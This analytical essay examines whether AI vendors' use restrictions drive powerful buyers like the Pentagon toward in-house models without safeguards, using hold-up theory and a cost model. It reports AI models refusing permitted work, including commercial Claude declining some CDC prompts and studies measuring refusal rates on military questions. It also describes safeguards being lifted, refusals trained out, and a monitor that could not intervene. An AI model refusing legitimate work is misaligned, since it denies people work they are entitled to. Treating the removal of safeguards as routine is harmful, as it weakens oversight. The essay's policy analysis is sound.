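# Whether vendors' use restrictions push powerful buyers toward in-house AI models without safeguards

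## What use restrictions are and what a buyer can do about them

A use restriction is a limit that a company selling access to a large AI model sets on what customers may do with it, whether by contract, by policy or by technical means. Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, forbids customers to design weapons with it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, rules out mass domestic surveillance. An ordinary customer who dislikes a restriction can complain or buy elsewhere. A government or a very large firm has more options, because it has money, engineers and sometimes the power to make law. The best-known clash came in early 2026, when the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) broke with Anthropic because the company would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

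Critics of use restrictions argue that a powerful buyer, if pushed too hard, will get its own model with no safeguards at all, which would be worse than a looser contract. A safeguard here is any measure that prevents or detects harmful use or behaviour of a model, whoever runs it. The critics could be right, but their claim also suits anyone who wants the restrictions gone, and it combines several predictions, each of which could be wrong independently of the others.

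### Four forms of restriction

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection in commercial Claude: the model's training, safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful activity in real time, and a usage policy. (That court ruled largely for Anthropic in August 2026. An appeals court upheld the company's blacklisting a month later, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported, but the two sides did not dispute these facts about the product.) This section splits the last layer in two, for a total of four forms of restriction, because a policy that a vendor publishes for everybody and a clause that it negotiates with one buyer change in different ways.

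A police force that wants a model to suggest whom to investigate first runs into the vendor's published usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans that use for customers in general, and the company may warn, throttle, suspend or cut off anyone it suspects of a breach. The vendor writes this policy alone and can change it whenever it chooses. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* describes one such change. Users had complained that a blanket approach to political content hindered policy research and civic education, so the company narrowed the political ban to deceptive uses and the targeting of voters.

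The police force might instead negotiate a contract clause that overrides the policy. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor restrictions for certain government customers where it judges the remaining protections adequate. Both parties must agree to change a clause, which can take months or a single weekend. OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on February 28 and had added new language on surveillance by March 2. A clause cannot by itself prevent a prohibited use. The district court called the restrictions on Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, "a purely contractual limit": Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the military used the model. Jessica Tillipman (2026) adds in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that a federal contractor in a dispute must typically keep performing and seek relief afterwards,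 usually in money. If the government uses the model through another company's platform, the relevant terms may even be in a separate agreement between that company and the developer.

Even if the force gets its clause, the model may still refuse the request, usually because its developer trained it to. Signing a contract doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Only someone who holds the parameters and can train them further can remove a refusal from the model itself. A vendor has to retrain and retest the model or supply a separate version, so this form of restriction changes more slowly than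 a web page.

The last form is the safety stack, meaning the filters, monitoring and access controls that a vendor runs around its model. A filter can block the police force's request even when the model would have answered it. This is the quickest form to change, since whoever runs the stack can update a classifier (a program that sorts requests into permitted and forbidden) without retraining the main model or asking the customer. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its stack in the Pentagon deployment, and it deploys only through the cloud so that it can keep running and updating its classifiers. Vendors can loosen a stack as easily as they tighten it, and Anthropic offers adjusted safeguards to approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. But a vendor has this control only while it runs the stack. The only part left on Claude Gov was a monitor that gave prompts risk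 scores, but it could not intervene and Anthropic could not read the scores.

The four forms can also contradict one another. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that requires "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services within 180 days. That language lets the buyer use the model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the vendor. The strategy also called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads that phrase as covering safety stacks and refusals as well as clauses, and asks which provision prevails if OpenAI's filters block a lawful use. The published parts of OpenAI's contract don't settle this. Filters or refusals can still restrict a buyer whose contract permits any lawful use.

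### How unusual this is

Technology vendors commonly limit how their products can be used. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) lists limits by geography, by industry and on use by children as examples, and notes that a buyer who dislikes a contract can find another. Governments accept such terms too. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Tillipman explains that when a US agency buys AI as a commercial product, the vendor's standard terms, including its acceptable use policy, are the starting point. The agency can ask for broader rights, but it gets them only if the vendor agrees, and the vendor often wants payment for them.

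A general-purpose model differs from most of what governments buy in two ways. First, the same product drafts slides and helps choose targets, so a vendor can't stay out of a line of business by not making a product for it and has to restrict use instead. Second, the model can refuse requests. Other products have technical locks (some drones will not fly near an airport), but those locks follow rules that the buyer can look up beforehand. A model's refusal depends on how it interprets a particular request, so nobody can list in advance everything it will refuse. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* cites a source familiar with the military negotiations who said that even the developers cannot fully predict or explain what their models will do in some situations. Some of what officials describe as a vendor's veto is probably this unpredictability.

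The same uncertainty gives vendors a largely nonpolitical reason to restrict use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. If he is right, a buyer who gets the restriction removed still has a model that is unreliable for that purpose.

### The buyer's choices

A buyer that objects to a restriction has six options. Each gives the buyer more control over the model than the one before, and generally requires more money and skill.

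1. **Accept the restriction.** The Pentagon did this at first: it took Anthropic's terms when it awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, as a comment from the University of Oxford points out.
2. **Bargain or coerce.** Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes early exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. By January 2026 the terms for the military also allowed offensive cyber operations. Coercion is open mainly to states. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions under the Defense Production Act.
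3. **Switch vendor.** The buyer looks for a company with terms it prefers. It gains a different set of restrictions, perhaps a much lighter one, and remains a customer.
4. **Host a vendor's model on its own machines.** The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, spoke of putting several models into "government-owned environments", in an interview that eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* quotes. A third company can also do the hosting. Claude reached classified networks on platforms and cloud services that Palantir and Amazon Web Services operated, according to Fortune (2026).
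5. **Adapt an open-weight model.** Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model and run it without the developer. The developer may attach licence terms, but it runs no safety stack around the buyer's copy and cannot switch that copy off. The buyer can train the model further, and can train refusals out of it or into it.
6. **Train its own model.** The buyer chooses the data, the training and every safeguard from the start, and pays for all of it.

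Only the last two produce an in-house model, meaning one whose behaviour the buyer can change without asking anyone, because it trained the model or holds the parameters and can alter them. Hosting a vendor's model does not meet this definition, though it does take away much of the vendor's power. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic told an appeals court it had no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed them. But a buyer that only hosts a model still has the refusals that the vendor trained in and is still bound by the contract. It also needs the vendor for the next version, which matters to a department that wants new models within 30 days of their public release.

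Some arrangements that sound in-house fail the same test. For example, if a defence contractor adapts an open-weight model, keeps the parameters and sells the army access, the army has only switched from one vendor to another.

### Three links in the claim

With these distinctions the critics' claim comes apart into three links:

1. The restriction makes the buyer feel exposed to the vendor.
2. That exposure leads the buyer to an in-house model, when it could have taken one of the first four options.
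3. The in-house model lacks safeguards.

All three links have to hold, and a chain of fairly plausible steps can be improbable as a whole. If, to use invented numbers, a buyer has a 90% chance of feeling exposed, then a 30% chance of going in-house, then a 50% chance of running the result without safeguards, the chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 14%. Even that overstates the restriction's effect, because some buyers would have built a model anyway, for speed, secrecy or national pride. An in-house model with few safeguards is also a loss only if the vendor's product would have had more of them in that buyer's hands, and Claude Gov shows how limited a vendor's safeguards can already be.

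The best case for the claim starts with the reaction of the Pentagon's leaders. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that Anthropic had called Palantir to ask whether the military had used its models in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. (Anthropic denies that an executive raised concerns about the raid.) In Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026), Michael calls this "a whoa moment" and says the department depended on one software provider, had no alternative, and feared that the provider might shut off access. Economists call the underlying problem hold-up, where one party makes investments it cannot recover elsewhere and the other then uses that dependence to demand better terms. A new vendor could also shut off access or demand better terms, so a buyer that takes the danger seriously has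 reason to want its own copy of the model's parameters. Start-ups already adapt open-weight models for classified settings, and an executive at one AI firm told Defense One that defence organisations are asking for control over the model, the data and the infrastructure. A buyer that left a vendor because of its model's refusals also has little reason to train refusals back in, especially if the buyer's official strategy treats imperfect alignment as a smaller risk than moving too slowly.

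The Pentagon, however, had the motive to build its own model and about as much money as any buyer on earth, and it switched vendors instead. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael estimated in September 2026 that the move of classified systems from Anthropic to other commercial models was about 90% complete. He concluded that the Pentagon should have several models because the lead changes every month, and a model built in-house would have to keep up with that pace too. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI first and allows internal development where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. It requires that no company be able to disable a system the military depends on, but agencies can secure this "through contractual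 clauses or other means", without owning the model. The Army did announce Project Aria, an effort to develop its own AI models and tools, during the dispute, but it was already preparing the project, and the stated aim was to solve soldiers' operational problems. As for the third link, a buyer can get safeguards removed without moving to an in-house model. Axios reported in February 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. A buyer that can get this from a vendor has little need to build a model to escape refusals, and a restriction is more likely to send its business to a more permissive competitor.

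## Hold-up theory and who depends on whom

Economists developed hold-up theory to explain why companies make some things themselves and buy others. When a buyer starts producing something it used to purchase, economists call this vertical integration. An agency that replaces a vendor's model with its own is vertically integrating, so the theory can be used to predict which buyers will do this and when.

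*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that firms exist, even though markets can coordinate production, because using markets has costs. A buyer has to discover prices and negotiate a separate contract for each purchase. One long contract avoids some of that work, but the buyer can't know years ahead exactly what it will want, so the contract only sets limits on what the supplier must do and the buyer fills in the details later. A firm may emerge when the buyer directs the work in this way, as when a worker agrees to follow an employer's instructions within certain limits.

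Coase thought the supplier might well be indifferent to which of several things the buyer ends up asking for, as a coal merchant probably is. But an AI vendor with use restrictions does care, so it is unwilling to leave all the details to the buyer. A contract that allowed any lawful use would put the vendor in roughly the position of Coase's employee, with the law as the only limit on the buyer's instructions.

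### How hold-up arises

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, described a more serious problem than haggling, which is that one party can exploit the other once the other has invested. In their example, the owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's costs. The only other interested publisher would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut its payment to a little over $3,500, and the owner still does better by accepting than by switching. The owner can lose up to $2,000 a day this way. The owner can also exploit the publisher if it can't find another press quickly, by alleging breakdowns or high maintenance costs and demanding more than $5,500.

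In general, hold-up develops like this:

1. The parties sign a contract that leaves some things open, because nobody can foresee and describe every situation.
2. At least one of them makes a relationship-specific investment, meaning spending that loses much of its value if the partner changes.
3. Circumstances change, or the other party notices that the investor can no longer leave cheaply.
4. The other party demands better terms. It can ask for anything up to the gap between the present deal and the investor's outside option, which is the best alternative the investor has if the deal ends.
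5. People who see this coming invest less in the first place, or pay for backups that they wouldn't otherwise need.

A demand for better terms only moves money from one party to the other. The waste comes from people forgoing investments and building backups because they expect such a demand.

A buyer that starts with many choices can still end up in this position. Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, observes that many suppliers can often compete for a contract at first. The winner then buys specialized equipment and its staff learn how the customer works, so rivals can't match it when the contract is up for renewal, and the buyer and seller depend on each other. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, calls this the fundamental transformation. He also argues that parties govern their contracts mainly through private arrangements rather than the courts.

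Courts are often too slow to help. The press owner could threaten to pull out the press, and even if that were plainly illegal, the newspaper would lose a great deal before a judge ruled. Klein and colleagues use this to explain why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't, because books can be delayed and a printer anywhere in the country can produce them. Something similar probably holds for AI, since an office that summarises regulations can wait a few weeks for a new model but a military headquarters in the middle of an operation can't.

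Vertical integration is only one remedy for hold-up. A supplier may keep its word because future business is worth more to it than a single gain from cheating, or the parties may agree on an arbitrator. Integration also has a drawback. As Williamson notes, an outside supplier with many customers can spread its costs over all of them, and a buyer that produces in-house gives up those savings. In-house production becomes attractive when the supplier's assets are so specialised to one buyer that there are no such savings to lose. Large AI models fit this condition badly, because training one is very expensive but the same base model can serve banks and armies. Most of the relationship-specific spending goes into the systems around the model. The theory therefore suggests that a buyer should own the parts it has tailored to itself and keep buying the model.

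### What ownership changes

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, noticed that these arguments don't explain why a self-interested supplier would behave any better as an employee. They argue that ownership changes only who decides whatever the contract does not settle, a power known as residual control rights. Suppose a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies and then wants another print run that the contract doesn't mention. Whoever owns the press decides whether to do the extra run, and can charge accordingly.

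When one party gains such a right, the other loses it. A small example, with invented figures in millions of dollars, shows why this matters. An agency can spend 60 on building a vendor's model into its systems, which will be worth 100 to it next year. The vendor can spend 30 on adapting the model to the agency's work, which will be worth another 80 to the agency whether or not the agency makes its own investment. Neither investment is useful with another partner, and neither party can describe its investment well enough to write it into a contract. Next year they bargain over the use of the model and split the gains equally.

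If the vendor holds the model's parameters, the agency gets nothing without the vendor's consent. The agency would have to spend 60 to create 100 in value, but it can expect only half of that value, so it doesn't invest. The vendor would spend 30 on an adaptation worth 80 and can expect half of that value, so it does invest. If the agency holds the parameters, it keeps the whole 100 and invests. But it could then use the vendor's adaptation without the vendor's consent, so the vendor would earn nothing from the adaptation and wouldn't invest.

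| Who holds the parameters | Agency's return on spending 60 | Vendor's return on spending 30 | Who invests | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 50 | 40 | Vendor only | 80 − 30 = 50 |
| Agency | 100 | 0 | Agency only | 100 − 60 = 40 |

If both invested, the joint gain would be 90, but neither form of ownership achieves this. Vendor ownership does slightly better with these numbers. If the integration were worth 115 instead of 100, the agency still wouldn't invest under vendor ownership (half of 115 is 57.5), but agency ownership would produce 55, more than vendor ownership would. The general rule in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) is that giving one party ownership is good to the extent that its investment matters more than the other's.

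A decent outside option can replace ownership. Suppose the vendor keeps the parameters, but the agency could move its integration to a rival and still get 70 of the 100 after paying the rival. The agency and the vendor then bargain over only the remaining 30. The agency receives 70 + 15 = 85, which exceeds its cost of 60, so it invests. The vendor still expects 40 from its adaptation and invests too, so the joint gain reaches 90. Any alternative worth more than 20 would be enough, because 20 plus half of the remaining 80 equals the agency's cost. This is a strong argument against the view that dependence drives buyers to build their own models, at least where several vendors compete.

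Middlemen make hold-up worse. Hart and Moore imagine a chef who could spend 100 on learning to cook seafood that a tycoon on a yacht would value at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, all three people have to agree on a deal after the chef has learned, so the chef expects a third of the gains, or 80, and doesn't learn. If the tycoon owns it, the chef can ignore the skipper, who is easy to replace, and expects half, or 120, which is enough to make learning worthwhile. An agency that reaches a model through another company's platform is in the same position as the chef in the first case if both the developer and the platform operator can block the deal.

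Owning an asset also doesn't bring the skill to use it. Williamson repeats a story from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi about Hungary importing a machine for blowing light bulbs. For a year it failed to produce a single flawless bulb, while an identical machine was working in Germany. A buyer that obtains a model's parameters but has no one who can train and maintain the model could have the same trouble, and would then depend on people with those skills instead of on the vendor.

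### Who has invested what in an AI contract

Applying the theory means estimating how much of each party's investment would keep its value if it changed partners. The buyer invests mainly in security accreditation (official approval to run the software on a protected network), integration with its own data and tools, and staff training. Much of this can carry over to a new model, including approval of the hosting platform, connections to databases, and general skill at working with language models. The buyer would lose approval of the particular model, prompts tuned to it, and the staff's sense of where it tends to go wrong. According to Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, the Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Anthropic's products, which suggests that its dependence was real but limited.

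The vendor invests as well. It may train a custom model, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, or place engineers with security clearances inside the agency, as OpenAI's agreement reportedly provides. The engineers can move to other work, but what they learned about one agency's classified systems is worth little elsewhere. Still, the vendor probably has less at stake than a company that designs an engine for one air force's fighter, since it sells the custom model's underlying base model to many other customers.

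Either side can therefore hold up the other. In a conceptual paper, *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) describe how a supplier gains leverage over a military buyer. The supplier can suspend, narrow, reprice or delay access, and an update can make the model less likely to process certain requests. They stress that none of this requires bad intent. In an opinion piece, *Why Did the Pentagon Turn on Anthropic?*, Shazhaev (2026), the founder of an AI company, adds that a lab can tighten its rules long before officials could renegotiate a contract or train their staff on another system, so even a slight change can break a workflow overnight.

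Wei and Shu's remedy is close to what the economics suggests. The state would own the layer that routes tasks, applies limits, keeps logs and requires human approval, while the commercial models behind it would remain replaceable. The state would then control the part that is specific to it without training a model.

The buyer can also demand new terms after signing, as the Pentagon's conduct illustrates fairly well. It accepted Anthropic's restrictions in July 2025, then required "any lawful use" language in January 2026, when Anthropic already had a custom model in classified use. Asking for new terms is not necessarily a breach, though, and Klein and colleagues call a party "opportunistic" only if it fails to fulfil the contract and the other party did not anticipate the failure.

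Governments can also make threats that the theory doesn't cover. The publisher can take at most $2,000 a day from the press owner, because the owner would leave if it took more. A government can damage a company's business with other customers, as the Pentagon threatened to do by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the company can no longer limit its losses by leaving. Rosen warns that the designation may have a chilling effect across the industry. Klein and colleagues made the same point about private investment in countries with opportunistic governments.

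### Restrictions announced in advance

By economists' own definitions, Anthropic's restrictions were mostly not a form of hold-up. Williamson defines opportunism as "self-interest seeking with guile", and a vendor that states a limit before the buyer signs and then keeps to it uses no guile and breaks no promise. A party that holds up another also wants something in return. A restriction therefore looks more like hold-up if the vendor added or tightened it after the buyer had invested, or if the vendor would drop it for enough money. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits when it awarded the contract, and the company let the relationship collapse rather than give up the last two, so the restrictions look like a matter of principle.

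A buyer may still react to a principled refusal as if it were hold-up, partly for economic reasons. In Grossman and Hart's model, the parties always reach an efficient deal, and ownership affects only how they divide the gains and what they invest beforehand. A vendor that acts on principle won't make that deal. Suppose that a forbidden use accounts for 30 of the agency's 100. A vendor interested only in profit would permit the use and take half its value, leaving the agency 15. A principled vendor would leave the agency nothing from that use, which makes it the worse partner there, however honest it has been.

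The buyer also can't see the vendor's motives. Williamson's argument holds even if only some companies are opportunistic, as long as they are hard to identify beforehand. A company that refuses on principle today may have different managers and a different policy in three years.

Even a buyer that trusts the vendor's motives may object to the vendor's residual control, because terms such as "mass surveillance" need interpretation and no contract lists every case. A government might agree that mass surveillance is wrong and still refuse to let a company decide whether a given intelligence programme qualifies. The buyer's needs may also change. A department that signed up for help with paperwork may later want the model for operations, and an existing restriction that never affected the paperwork then becomes a serious obstacle.

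Advance notice does help, because an agency that knows the limit can leave the 30 out of its calculations before it spends anything, or give that work to another supplier from the start. The theory thus supports the critics' first link more than their second. A buyer can reasonably feel exposed even when nobody has held it up, but if a vendor refuses only one use, the buyer has reason to find another source for that use, which is much cheaper than replacing the vendor for everything.

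### Tests on aircraft parts and engines

The best-known early test of the theory is Masten's *The Organization of Production* (1984). He examined which of 1,887 components of a large aerospace system the contractor made itself. The contractor's staff had rated each component for its complexity and for how specialised its design was. Masten estimated a probability of about 92% that the contractor would make a component in-house if it was both complex and specialised, and 31% if it was specialised but simple. The figure was 2% or less for components that were not specialised, even if they were complex.

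A general-purpose AI model is extremely complex but not very specialised, and this contractor almost always bought components of that kind, so it would probably have bought the model too. The comparison is loose, since the data come from one company and suppliers of aircraft parts don't restrict whom the aircraft may be used to attack. Still, it suggests that the difficulty of a technology does not lead buyers to make it themselves.

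Military engine contracts provide evidence on a different choice, how much to settle in advance. *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts* (Crocker and Reynolds, 1993) argues that parties leave gaps on purpose, and tests this on Air Force engine purchases. A more complete contract reduces later opportunism but costs more to draft, so the best contract balances the two. *Relational Contract* (Reynolds, 1989), an earlier thesis that Crocker supervised, describes a version of the test with 44 data points from 13 contracts with two manufacturers. Reynolds measured how tightly each contract fixed the price at the outset and compared this with the time until performance, technological uncertainty (proxied by engineering change proposals) and each firm's record of litigated disputes.

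Contracts were looser when performance was further in the future or the technology was more uncertain, and tighter when the manufacturer had a worse reputation. The results held under several estimation methods, but the sample was small, with 44 observations from two firms. AI technology changes quickly, which favours loose contracts, but after the events of 2026 neither side has much reason to trust the other, which favours tight ones.

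The Air Force's engine purchases also show that a military buyer with ample reason to resent its dependence on one supplier can respond by finding a second. In the 1970s the Navy cancelled its share of a joint order from the manufacturer Pratt & Whitney. The Air Force then had to renegotiate what had become a sole-source contract, and its costs rose by $522 million, according to an account in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*. Some of this increase may reflect a smaller order. After the engine developed serious faults in service, the Air Force made Pratt & Whitney compete with General Electric in what became known as the Great Engine War. Camm and Glennan (1993), in *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, call the resulting development programmes exceptionally successful, partly because both firms made small changes to existing engines.

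Lafontaine and Slade (2007) reviewed the wider literature in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* and found that, across many industries, companies are more likely to integrate when investments are more relationship-specific, much as Williamson and Klein predicted. Researchers have tested Grossman and Hart's theory far less, because its predictions depend on how much each party's investment would respond to ownership, which is very hard to observe. Most of the studies also report correlations, and specificity may result from the decision to integrate, since a company that plans to make a part itself may design it to be specialised. The studies also cover profit-seeking firms, so they provide little evidence about a government that would pay heavily to avoid being refused.

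### The dispute over Fisher Body

The most famous example of hold-up is the dispute between General Motors and Fisher Body, though it may not have been hold-up at all. In the account by Klein and colleagues, the carmaker signed a ten-year contract in 1919 with Fisher, which made closed metal car bodies. The contract set the price at cost plus 17.6%, with compulsory arbitration and safeguards against overcharging. To persuade Fisher to buy specialised stamping machines, General Motors also promised to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher. This promise was meant to protect Fisher from hold-up, but it exposed General Motors to hold-up when demand for closed cars soared. General Motors came to think the price far too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants. By 1924 General Motors found the arrangement intolerable, and it completed a merger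 with Fisher in 1926.

Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, wrote that he had always considered this work an extension of Coase's 1937 article. Coase disagreed with the hold-up story. In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000), he found no sign in the historical record that Fisher had held anybody up. Fisher had built plants close to General Motors' assembly plants before the merger. General Motors had also bought 60% of Fisher in 1919. Klein and colleagues mention this purchase only in a footnote, where they add that the Fisher brothers seem to have kept control. Coase concluded that General Motors bought the rest largely to bring the brothers more fully into its management.

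Robert Freeland's *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* (2000) went further, arguing that the merger made General Motors more vulnerable to the brothers, whose skills it now needed inside the company. Klein defended his account in several later articles, so the matter is not entirely settled, but Coase's evidence on the plants is hard to reconcile with Klein's original version.

A specialised investment, an incomplete contract and a quarrel about price preceded the merger, which made the hold-up story attractive, but these facts don't establish that the quarrel caused the merger. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) concedes that people could explain almost any arrangement after the fact by invoking some transaction cost. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. The Army was already preparing Project Aria before the dispute with Anthropic, although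 the project's date alone would suggest that it was a reaction. To attribute an in-house model to a vendor's restriction, one would want plans and budgets from before the quarrel, and a comparison with buyers who faced the same restriction and built nothing.

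## Calculating when a restriction makes leaving worthwhile

A buyer worried about relying on a vendor still has to decide whether leaving is worthwhile. That depends first on how much of its work the restriction blocks. In 2026, two groups of researchers measured how often language models refuse military questions. One group found refusal rates as high as 98.2%, and the other found none above 1.7%.

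### How much a restriction blocks

The high figure comes from FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. They had US Army veterans, one with 20 years in the Special Forces, write 221 questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model would probably refuse. They tested 31 public models and 3 military ones on these questions. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and another language model then sorted the replies it flagged into flat refusals, deflections (vague answers or changes of subject) and lack of knowledge.

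Flat refusal rates ranged from about 26% for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 95% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet also returned blank replies to about 13%, probably because of filters around the model. Some of the differences don't seem to reflect company policy. For example, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast refused 42% with its reasoning mode off and 83% with it on.

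The researchers all worked for EdgeRunner AI, a company that adapts open-weight models for soldiers. The company benefits if military buyers believe that ordinary models are useless to them, and the paper recommends designing military models from the ground up. It also describes reducing refusals in one of the company's models, with some loss of accuracy. But one result is unflattering to the company. Its own 20-billion-parameter military model, adapted from an OpenAI open-weight model, refused 97% of the questions, the same share as the original. A buyer that adapts a model for its own work can evidently inherit its refusals.

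The low figure comes from *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a test of 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics regulations. Researchers at Virginia Tech built it with funding from the US Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation. They have no model to sell, though they would like procurement officers to use their test. The questions cover, for example, what limits an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians, and how an ethics official should respond to a query about a senior officer's financial disclosure. Of the 21 models tested, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Next 80B refused the most questions, with 9 refusals.

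The veterans looked for questions that would provoke refusals, whereas the Virginia Tech team reviewed its ARMOR questions by hand to keep violence out, so that keywords wouldn't trigger a sensitive filter. A model can also answer ARMOR's multiple-choice questions about doctrine with a single letter, which gives no one operational help. The same models therefore had very different refusal rates on the two tests. DeepSeek R1 refused 26% of the veterans' questions and 1.3% of ARMOR's. GPT-5 Mini refused 95% of the veterans' questions and isn't listed among the models that refused any of ARMOR's.

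Even modest changes to the questions affect refusal rates. FitzGerald and colleagues had language models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, and every model refused a smaller share of the variations than of the originals. GPT-4.1's rate, for example, fell from 87% to 52%. The ranking of the models stayed much the same, so the test is probably better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model will refuse a soldier.

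Neither test samples what military users actually ask. A buyer also needs to know what share of the model's value it would lose, which a refusal rate doesn't measure. The buyer can make a rough estimate by multiplying the share of value that comes from sensitive questions by the share of those questions that the model fails to answer. Suppose that questions like the veterans' account for 5% of a model's value to an agency. Claude 4.5 Opus failed to answer 61% of them, counting deflections and blanks, so the agency would lose about 3% of the value. With GPT-5.2, which failed on 96%, it would lose a little under 5%. These estimates are too high if staff can do the refused tasks another way, and too low if the contract also forbids things that the model would do.

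### A formula for comparing the choices

A buyer can compare its choices by estimating the yearly net value, N, of each:

N = v(1 − g)(1 − b) − qD − c − S/T

- v is the value of a year's full use of the best available model.
- g is the capability shortfall, the share of that value lost because the chosen model is weaker than the best one.
- b is the share of the remaining value that restrictions and refusals block.
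- q is the chance that the buyer is cut off in a given year, and D is the loss if that happens.
- c is the yearly running cost.
- S is the one-time cost of moving to the model or building it, spread over T years.

All the inputs in the example below are invented, and money is in millions of dollars. Full use is worth 1,000 a year, being cut off would cost 500, and the buyer spreads one-time costs over five years.

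| Choice | g | b | q | c | S | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the restriction | 0 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 100 | 0 | 780 |
| Switch vendor | 0.05 | 0 | 0.03 | 100 | 200 | 795 |
| Adapt an open-weight model | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 250 | 620 |
| Train its own model | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 3,000 | −200 |

Accepting the restriction leaves the buyer with 780, after subtracting 20 for the blocked uses, 0.20 × 500 = 100 for the risk of being cut off, and 100 for running costs. Switching to the rival is slightly better, even though its model is weaker and the move costs 200, because the buyer is much less worried about losing access.

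The buyer therefore expects to lose five times as much from a possible cut-off as from the blocked uses. If the vendor could convince the buyer that the yearly chance of a cut-off was below 17%, down from 20%, the buyer would do better to stay, even with the restriction unchanged. A dispute over a restriction is one of the likelier reasons for a cut-off, but a vendor can reduce the expected loss from a cut-off without lifting the restriction, for instance by promising a long notice period.

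Without a rival vendor, the buyer must choose between accepting the restriction and using an open-weight model in-house. The open-weight model is better only if the restriction blocks more than 18% of the value, since 1,000 × 0.82 − 200 = 620. This threshold is nine times the share in the example. If the restriction blocked only questions like the veterans', these would have to provide about 19% of the model's value for GPT-5.2 to reach the threshold, and about 30% for Claude 4.5 Opus. A unit that plans strikes could be close to these shares, but an office that mostly summarises documents is far below them.

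Switching vendors restores the blocked uses only if the vendors' terms differ. If every vendor adopted the same restriction, an open-weight model would be better than switching once that restriction blocked a little over 18% of the value. A narrow restriction shared by all vendors is therefore unlikely to drive buyers in-house, but a broad one could drive some of them there.

A very large buyer can spread fixed costs, both running and one-time, over so much use that they become negligible. An in-house model then gives v(1 − g), and accepting the restriction gives v(1 − b) − qD. The in-house model is better only if g is below about b + qD/v, which in the example is 0.02 + 100/1,000 = 0.12. This assumes that the loss from a cut-off grows in proportion to the buyer's use. Neither in-house model in the table meets this condition, so no amount of growth would make either of them better than accepting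 the restriction. To be better than switching to a rival vendor, a very large buyer's in-house model would need an even smaller shortfall, below 0.065.

If the shortfall were only 0.10, the buyer's size would start to affect the decision. Using an open-weight model would be better than accepting the restriction for a buyer 1.5 times as large as the one in the example. Training a model from scratch would be better only for a buyer more than 40 times as large, with $40 billion a year of value at stake. Both figures assume that costs stay the same as use grows, but the vendor's bill and the buyer's own computing bill would both rise.

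### How far behind open-weight models are

The size of g matters more than any other input for an in-house model, but researchers usually report a related quantity, the time by which open-weight models trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag by finding the first day on which a public closed model had matched the best open-weight model's score on a combined index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The American figure is more relevant to a US defence agency, which would probably be unwilling to rely on a Chinese model. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

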